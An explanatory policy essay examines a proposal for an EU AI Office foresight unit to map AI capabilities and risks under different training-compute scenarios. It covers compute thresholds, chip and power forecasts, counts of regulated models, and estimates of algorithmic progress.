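# Mapping AI capabilities and risks under different compute scenarios, with academia and civil society

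## The proposal and the terms it relies on

In AI, compute means computing power. A compute scenario is a stated path of how much of it AI developers will have over the coming years. Analysts assume several such paths and ask what AI systems might become able to do under each, and what harm might follow. Climate researchers similarly take a set of emissions paths and estimate the warming under each. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) draw this comparison in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as their model.

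The proposal comes from *Advanced AI*, a 2024 briefing on compute for EU policymakers by Daan Juijn, an analyst at the think tank International Center for Future Generations (now the Centre for Future Generations). The fourth of its five recommendations is that the European Commission create a foresight unit inside the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act on the most general AI models. The unit would study compute trends to arrive at "several quantitative scenarios of future training compute budgets and inference capacities", then work with academia and civil society to map the types of capabilities and risks that might arise "for each of these scenarios". The words "for each of these scenarios" appear only in the briefing's summary. The full text of the recommendation has the looser phrase "building on those scenarios". The summary's wording is more useful because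 under it the unit would have to map each scenario separately.

Juijn made the proposal because he feared that the AI Act would again fall behind the technology, this time before the EU had properly tried to enforce it. EU lawmakers had already had to rework the Act substantially once general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began to attract the world's attention, which Juijn attributes to a lack of foresight. The AI Office already had the task of monitoring how AI markets and technologies evolve, but monitoring covers what has already happened. Juijn gives AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, as an example of what foresight might catch. Developers can build agents fairly easily on top of a large model, so lawmakers might need to move some duties from the firm that sells the agent to the firm that trained the underlying model. He wanted officials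 to work that out before agents were common.

He gives no method for the second job. He does not say which academics or organisations the unit should invite, what form the map should take, or how the unit should settle disagreements among the people drawing it. He also does not explain how to derive a list of abilities from a number of arithmetic operations. This last gap is harder to fill, and Juijn acknowledges the difficulty elsewhere in the briefing, where he writes that developers can expect more compute to make a model more capable but cannot reliably predict in what ways.

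### The terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines compute broadly, as the chips, software and data centres that AI development needs. Scenario builders mostly use the word to mean an amount of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one multiplication or one addition. Working out the bill for two loaves at €3 and four apples at €0.50 takes three FLOP: two multiplications and one addition.

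A count of FLOP is a total, and it is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is a speed. The two differ in the same way as the distance a car has covered and its speedometer reading. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020 that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Over a week, or 604,800 seconds, that comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 530,000 of these chips for a week, or about 41,000 for three months. In practice it would need more, because chips in a real run never reach their rated speed.

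Training is the process by which a model learns from data. To train a phone keyboard to suggest the next word, its maker runs software over a vast number of sentences and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its guesses improve. Inference is running the finished model, which happens each time the keyboard suggests a word. A single inference uses very little compute compared with training, but the total grows with the number of users and with how long a developer lets the model reason before it answers. R&D compute is a developer's training compute plus the compute it uses for experiments, which for the keyboard would include the dozen trial versions its maker discarded before settling on a design.

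A capability is a kind of task that a system can perform at a stated reliability, such as translating a rental contract from Polish into German with no substantive errors in nine contracts out of ten. Juijn's definition covers only the task. Bengio and colleagues also include how competently the system performs it and under what conditions. A map needs this addition because a system that succeeds one time in ten calls for a different response from one that succeeds nine times in ten.

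Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. They distinguish it from a hazard, which is anything with the potential to cause harm. For example, a loose stair carpet is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on how many people use the stairs, how old they are and whether there is a handrail. In an empty house, the risk is close to zero.

These terms help explain why Juijn asked for two quantities in the first step. The training budget limits how capable the best single model can be, and inference capacity limits how many copies of it can run at once and how long each can work on a problem. A scenario with modest training runs and abundant inference would produce many competent systems, while the reverse would produce a few very strong ones that hardly anybody could afford to use. Oddly, his list leaves out compute for experiments, even though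 the same briefing explains at some length that developers find better algorithms mainly by trying things out, and that the supply of compute limits how much they can try.

### One number in three roles

In this literature, 10^26 FLOP appears as a scenario, a forecast and a legal threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of that size would cost about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and experiments. Juijn estimated that buying a large enough cluster would cost more than $500 million.

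In a scenario, the compute figure is a premise. An analyst in 2024 could have supposed that the largest training run of 2025 would use 10^26 FLOP and that no developer would exceed it before 2028. Nobody can refute a supposition, though critics can object that it is far-fetched or has no interesting implications. The analyst may keep it anyway because a government would want to know what such a plateau would look like.

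A forecast is a claim about the world that events will confirm or contradict. For example, Juijn wrote that if compute trends continued, developers would likely release models above 10^26 FLOP before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect, which he expected in July 2025. "Likely" is vague, and a percentage would have made the forecast easier to score.

A compute threshold is a policy decision, not a prediction. US Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same figure to define a "frontier model". Juijn also proposed it as the point above which EU law should presume "severe systemic risk", one tier above the EU AI Act's existing threshold of 10^25.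 A threshold can be too low and cover harmless models, or too high and miss dangerous ones, and lawmakers can change it at any time. California's Department of Technology must review the state law's definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on which stages of training are counted. California's figure includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, the large first stage in which a model learns from bulk data, partly because developers modify a finished model so many times. If a developer spends 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and a tenth as much again on later stages, the total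 is 1.045 × 10^26. The model would fall under the Californian law, but not under a rule with the same threshold that counted only pre-training. Anyone who builds a compute scenario also has to decide which stages to count before its figures can be interpreted.

### Why compute

AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, and a foresight unit could in principle build its scenarios around any of these. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues used their own judgement to rate the four inputs on properties that make an input easier to govern.

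| Input | Can outsiders detect it? | Can its owner withhold it? | Can anyone count it? | Do few firms supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Compute is easier to monitor and control than other inputs to AI because it is physical. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws as much power as a town, which makes it hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another, whereas a published algorithm can be copied freely and cannot be recalled. Chips also come in units with known specifications, so analysts can add them up. Finally, a few companies control the supply. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC,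 made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could build, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips.

The authors acknowledge several caveats. A satellite image may show a data centre without revealing which models run inside it, and most large data centres also do a good deal of non-AI computing. Finding out more would mean asking the owners to monitor their customers, which raises privacy problems. Detection would become harder if developers learned to spread a training run across many smaller sites. Supply could also become less concentrated.

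These properties are not equally useful to a foresight unit. Withholding chips is a way for a government to act on a map, but it doesn't help the unit draw one. To build scenarios, the unit needs chips to be detectable and countable. It also needs there to be few suppliers, because it can then learn a great deal from a few companies' production plans about what everyone else will be able to buy.

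Analysts may focus on compute because it is easy to observe, and Heim and Koessler largely concede this. They write that direct estimates of risk and tests of a model's capabilities are better guides to danger but far harder to obtain. Regulators can test an existing model, but a foresight unit cannot test one that nobody has trained yet. Training compute is one of the few things about such a model that anyone can estimate in advance. That seems a sufficient reason for a foresight unit to begin with compute, though it does not establish how useful compute will be for the rest of the analysis.

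### The argument in four premises

Juijn never sets his reasoning out formally, but the recommendation makes sense only if four things are true, at least roughly.

1. Analysts can bound future compute. They can name a low path and a high path and have good grounds for expecting the real one to fall between them.
2. Compute predicts capability, once analysts have adjusted it for better algorithms and for models that reason longer.
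3. Capability indicates risk.
4. People outside government and the AI companies improve the map.

The first premise has support, since chips, power stations and loans all take time to arrange and leave evidence. But growth compounds, so small disagreements about the rate become large ones about the level. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by 1,024, while twofold growth would multiply it by 32. A map that has to cover both outcomes, which differ by a factor of 32, may be too vague to be useful.

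Heim and Koessler join the second and third premises in a single chain. Training compute correlates with a model's loss, which is its error on the training task, loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. The link from compute to loss is the best established, through fitted formulas called scaling laws. The link from loss to capabilities is looser, because loss can fall smoothly while performance on a particular task jumps or temporarily gets worse. The link from capabilities to risk depends heavily on circumstances outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong.

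None of the three correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. As an illustration, suppose that each link had a correlation of 0.8, that the relationships were linear, and that each quantity affected risk only through the next one in the chain. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and differences in compute would account for roughly a quarter of the differences in risk. Nobody has measured the real values, but the example suggests that a unit that looked only at compute, and did not separately examine capabilities and the circumstances of their use, would miss most of the differences in risk.

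The fourth premise gets the least support in Juijn's briefing. The closest he comes to arguing for it is under another recommendation, where he raises concerns about staffing. The AI Office planned to hire about 100 people by the end of 2025, only some of them technical specialists, and it offered €50,000 to €60,000 a year for work that the large AI companies paid more than $400,000 for. He suggests that academics and civil society groups could fill part of the gap, for example by developing test methods. This is a reason to bring in more people, but it gives little reason to think outsiders know things that officials and companies do not. He also notes that academia has fallen behind the frontier because it lacks compute, which is a reason against asking academics to predict what the next large model will do. The third premise provides a better argument. If risk depends so heavily on circumstances,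 people who know how a hospital, a power grid or a warehouse runs have information that no estimate of compute contains.

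## Building compute scenarios from spending, chips and power

Scenario builders usually start from money. They estimate what a developer will spend on compute, multiply that by the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys, and then decide how much of the total goes into a single model:

total compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

training compute = total compute × share given to one training run

OpenAI, for example, spent about $16 billion on rented compute in 2025, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the power of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the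 end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. If it averaged 1 million over the year and the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, they would have performed about 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 31.5 million seconds, or roughly 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price implied more than twice as many FLOP per dollar.

The same method gives a figure for 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year. Romeo Dean, a forecaster, expects each dollar to buy about 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before (Dean, 2025, *Compute Forecast*). Together, these figures imply about 4 × 10^28 FLOP for everything OpenAI does in 2026.

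### How developers divide the compute

The share that goes to one training run is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. It also found that final training runs used less than half of R&D compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the largest publicly estimated by 2025, would have used only 5% of a compute budget the size of OpenAI's.

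Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives a more recent split. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A year earlier, the customers' share was at most 44%. The filing does not separate training from experiments, so it still doesn't show how large any single run was.

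Dean guessed that in 2024 OpenAI put 40% of its compute into training runs and only 4% into experiments, with most of the rest going to customers and to generating artificial training data. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that experiments used more of OpenAI's R&D compute than final runs did. Dean calls his breakdown a best guess rather than an informed forecast. The discrepancy matters because anyone who gives training runs too large a share will overestimate the largest model's training compute by the same factor.

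A developer can also spend more on compute overall while using less of it to train its flagship model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, according to Epoch AI, but OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, its pre-training alone would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A smooth trend line through the largest training runs therefore describes the frontier as a whole, and individual flagship models can fall well below it.

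Juijn also asked for scenarios of inference capacity. Scenario builders can estimate this from the memory on AI chips, since every running copy of a model needs some. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million AI agents on frontier models at once. Because this range is fivefold, a chip count gives only a rough guide to the number of working copies.

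### What power, chips, data and time allow

A spending plan may require more electricity or chips than anyone can supply. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the most thorough attempt to find those limits. It examines whether the training compute of the largest models can keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, to reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It concludes that this is probably possible if developers are willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. It assumes training runs of two to nine months and considers each limit separately.

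| Limit in 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1–5 GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| AI chips (20–400 million H100-equivalents) | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Delays limit training runs because a model must finish one training step before it begins the next, and larger models need more steps in sequence. But this limit is distant, and Epoch AI expected power to run short first. To estimate demand, it started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and a 27-megawatt cluster to train. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that saving, and longer runs to spread the work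 over three times as many days. Together, these changes would cut power demand by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

On the supply side, they projected that US data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. They assumed that the leading company would have a third of this and could devote 80% of its share to one run, which comes to 8 GW. The margin over 6 GW is thin, because the supply for AI is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. The 60 GW figure assumes 8% annual growth in other uses. At 11%, the top of the forecast range they cite, other uses would take about 69 GW, and the leading company could devote only 5.5 GW to its run.

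Limits on the length of training runs will also start to slow growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a developer that trains for too long misses out on newer, better methods, and beyond about nine months it would do better to start later. Frontier runs should reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If training compute is growing fourfold a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, growth would drop to about 2.9-fold once runs stop lengthening, unless developers added chips faster.

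### Two forecasts of the world's AI compute

Dean based his forecast on what factories could produce rather than on a target. He wrote it in April 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. He multiplied two growth rates. Each year, chips would do 1.35 times as much work per unit of area, and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. He based the second rate on what he judged to be the slowest steps in production, which were making fast memory and the packaging that joins it to processors. He expected capacity in both to double every year, then divided this growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. He projected that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

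Dean then assumed that the leading company's share of the stock would grow about 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. To estimate the largest single run from April 2026 to March 2027, he started with a world stock of 38 million H100-equivalents. He assigned 14% of it to the leading company and 36% of that share to training, which left 1.9 million. Running for a year at 30% of rated speed, these would perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

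His figures for the stock of chips have held up well. He projected 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million and that perhaps 16 million were running. His projection for training runs looks less accurate. He expected a training run of 10^27 FLOP to finish by May 2025, but the largest published estimate for that year is half that size. Both results would make sense if his total was about right and the share he assigned to training was too high.

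Dean's forecast stops at 2027, after which he thought a shortage of silicon wafers would slow the growth of chip output from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, continues the projection to 2031 and assumes a similar slowdown. It projects that AI data centres worldwide will grow from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031, with annual growth falling from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. As a check, it also estimates that there will be about 700 of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips by 2031. These could in theory produce chips for 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. If only half of that capacity went to AI, it would still cover 390 to 430 GW.

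The forecast is in gigawatts of electricity, so comparing it with the others requires converting it to compute. A twelvefold rise over five or six years is 1.5- to 1.65-fold a year. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the gain in computing per watt at 1.28-fold a year, so compute would roughly double every year. The conversion also changes regional shares. China has about 11% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips use more power for the same work. Europe has about 5%, and Europe 2031 projects only a slightly larger share in 2031 unless policy changes.

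Europe 2031 draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's earlier numbers, so agreement between the two forecasts is weak evidence that either is right.

### Money and data centres in 2026

Investment has so far kept pace with the forecasts. The largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects over $1 trillion for 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the figure for all of 2026 at nearly $700 billion, some of which pays for leases and power contracts rather than chips. Epoch AI's broader May estimate, which covers all AI investment, is close to $1 trillion a year. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so doubling the world's 30 GW of capacity in a year would cost about $1.1 trillion, a little more than the industry is spending.

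AI developers are also committing to compute purchases further in advance. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver. Because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, contracts already determine much of the first year or two of any scenario.

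The later years depend on how long investors keep paying. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on developers. But the cloud companies' investment was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's May analysis also describes a later limit. Anthropic and OpenAI used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry, and fourfold growth would require global investment to more than double each year. The analysis considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

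The physical build-out is similarly fast but uneven. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Yet it expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, until the second half of 2027, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

### Three running scenarios

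The three scenarios below start from a largest training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and differ only in how fast that figure grows. They are illustrative calculations without assigned probabilities. The last column uses the 2025 price calculated above for OpenAI and assumes Dean's 1.4-fold annual improvement.

| Path | Growth a year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Cost of the 2030 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
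| Low | 2x | 1.0 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 8.0 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 | $5 billion |
| Middle | 3x | 1.5 × 10^27 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 4.1 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^29 | $38 billion |
| High | 5x | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^29 | 1.6 × 10^30 | $490 billion |

The Europe 2031 forecast implies twofold growth in the world's compute, so the low path describes a developer whose largest run keeps a constant share of the total. Threefold growth is roughly the historical trend without the contribution from longer runs. Fivefold growth is the upper end of the trend over the past decade.

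Developers have already arranged nearly everything the low path requires. A $5 billion run would take 5% of a $100 billion annual budget, and Anthropic's contracts already come to about that much. The middle path ends slightly below the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI in 2024 judged feasible.

The high path ends at eight times that estimate, which is too large for any single campus in the 2024 study and close to the most that a network of US sites could power. It needs more chips than the study's central estimate but fits within its upper range, and data and delays would probably not stop it. xAI aims to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which could perform about 10^28 FLOP in nine months at 30% of rated speed. The high path already requires more than that in 2027, so a developer would have to link several sites or use less precise arithmetic.

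Power may turn out to be a weaker objection to the high path than it seemed in 2024, when Epoch AI allowed 30 GW for AI in the US by 2030. Europe 2031 puts the world total at about that level already. The final run would draw between 35 and 47 GW by the 2024 study's figures, or around a tenth of the 370 GW forecast for 2031. But in later work with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI expected the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW. Cost is a stronger objection. At $490 billion, one training run would take up half of what the world now invests in AI in a year. The high path is still worth mapping as a stress test, but a foresight unit should not treat it as equally likely.

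### From a scenario to a count of regulated models

A regulator will want to know how many models a legal threshold would cover under each path. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this number to the end of 2028. They projected the compute available for AI, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 30–40% of it to training released models. They then divided that portion among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017–2023. In those years, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of all training compute, and the next size bracket down used about a tenth as much. They let the largest model's share of the year's training compute vary from about 5% to 50%.

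Their method reduces to a short formula. If the largest run of the year uses M FLOP and accounts for a share s of all training compute, then the number of new models above a threshold T is about (1/s) × ln(M/T), where ln is the natural logarithm. The midpoint of their range for s is about 16%, so 1/s is 6.3. For models within a factor of ten of the largest, the formula gives 6.3 × ln(10), or 14.5 a year, compared with 14 to 16 in their full simulation. The formula doesn't depend on the growth rate, which is why they find that a threshold tied to the largest existing model would capture a steady number each year.

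Applying the formula to the three paths for each year from 2025 gives the following totals by the end of 2028. The first row includes the 23 models that their simulation places above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Low path | Middle path | High path | Kumar and Manning's median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 148 | 163 | 182 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 (California) | 67 | 82 | 102 | 81 (45–148) |
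| 10^27 | 13 | 28 | 48 | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 3 (0–8) |

The choice of scenario makes little difference at the EU's existing threshold. Whether the largest training run grew twofold or fivefold a year, the AI Office would have roughly 150 to 180 models to consider, and uncertainty about how many developers compete at the frontier matters more. At a threshold of 10^28 FLOP, the choice of scenario determines whether there are any models to regulate. A unit that wants its scenarios to inform threshold design should therefore concentrate on the higher thresholds.

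The counts are less certain than the table suggests. Kumar and Manning report that their 90% intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but this was to be expected because they had fitted the model to data from those years. Their source, an Epoch AI database, includes only notable models and so misses some smaller ones. Their main input was Dean's growth rate, which they gave three times the weight of the historical trend, and they also used his split of compute between training and other uses. Dean put training's share of compute in 2024 at 40%, but another economic model they cite put it at 90%. A model above the threshold may also fall outside the law, because the EU does not regulate models that developers offer only elsewhere. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, which is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24 by the end of 2026,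 but both projections use Epoch AI's data.

### The missing starting point

All three paths begin in 2025 because public data is sparse after that. As of late November 2026, neither the developers of 2026's closed frontier models nor Epoch AI appears to have published a training compute estimate for any of them, though informal guesses circulate. Epoch AI acknowledges in a note to its May analysis that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

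Spending gives a rough bound on the compute used in a training run. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as it did in 2025, that would buy about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. If one final run took a tenth of this compute, the model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, no more than the largest run of 2025. If the run took half, the model used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which matches the high path for 2026. The spending figures are therefore consistent with both no growth in the largest run since 2025 and fivefold growth.

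An error in the starting point shifts a whole path earlier or later. If the true figure were five times higher, the low path would reach every level 2.3 years sooner, the middle path 1.5 years sooner and the high path one year sooner. On a map that ends in 2030, these shifts are as large as the difference between neighbouring scenarios.

A foresight unit could reduce the problem by giving a single figure for a leading developer's total compute in each scenario and a range for its largest training run, because outsiders can estimate the total much better than the largest run. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so the upper bound is less than twice the lower.

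## Adjusting a compute budget for better algorithms and longer reasoning

A FLOP in 2030 will probably achieve more than a FLOP in 2025, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less arithmetic. Analysts allow for this by converting a budget into effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, using methods that need only a third as much compute as those of 2025 for the same result. The model's effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 terms. If training compute doubles and efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines growth in hardware, investment and algorithms in this way, and conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

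Analysts usually call the efficiency gain algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. They disagree widely about how fast it is. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year.

### Why the estimates conflict

The figure of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, showing how well each predicted the next piece of text in standard collections. They started from a known scaling law:

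L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no amount of training removes. It was mostly left out because it could not be estimated well. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

Researchers measured algorithmic progress by treating each parameter and each piece of text as counting for a little more every year, then finding the rates that best explained why newer models beat older ones of the same size. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls about 2.7-fold a year (2^(12/8.4)).

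This study covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. In a later Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls that assumption clearly false and acknowledges that it could have substantially biased the result in either direction.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress by what models can do. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then assumed that:

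capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Comparing models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

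That average comes from only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations imply progress of 5x and 4x a year, and the third implies 20x. Extra compute seemed to add less capability in the third generation, so the formula attributes more of the field's improvement to better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of this result but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range is 1x to 50x.

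The highest figures instead measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. They come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. For each level of capability, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of the data fell about 60-fold. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released two Qwen models 7.5 months apart, and the second outperformed the first with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold fall per year.

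Scher's estimates range from 2x a year at one capability level to 30,000x at another. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued in the comments that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had driven the results. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 16x and 44x. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. For the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model, close to Shah's forecast of about 13-fold.

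Catch-up is faster partly because a follower can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. A leader cannot distil a model that nobody has built yet, so Scher's rates should not be used to calculate the leaders' effective compute. They are useful for estimating how quickly others will follow.

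Even for the leaders, 3x is probably too low, because it leaves out improvements in the later stages of training. Ho's best guess for all of training is now 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates near 3x, a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a finding of about 3x based on the falling price of using models. But the second concerns the cost of running models, so it is weak evidence about training.

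### Gains that grow with scale

These estimates also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, these innovations improved training efficiency by a factor of less than ten. Most seemed to save the same proportion of compute at every model size tested.

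The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Transformers needed about an eighth as much compute as LSTMs to reach a low standard of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher standard that took more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and added a second gain that depends on scale, from a better balance between model size and training data. They estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the better balance accounted for 88% of that gain.

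The extrapolation is very long. According to Epoch AI, they trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP, while the 2023 budgets they extrapolated to were about 10^22 FLOP. They also didn't test changes in data, which may matter more than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, training was 12 times as efficient with the newest data as with the oldest, and 3.7 times as efficient with the newest methods as with the oldest. Patel and Han doubt that better data would help big models as much, because big models have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

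Multiplying those two gains gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall. The gains from the individual innovations they studied multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains from individual innovations will therefore probably overestimate progress.

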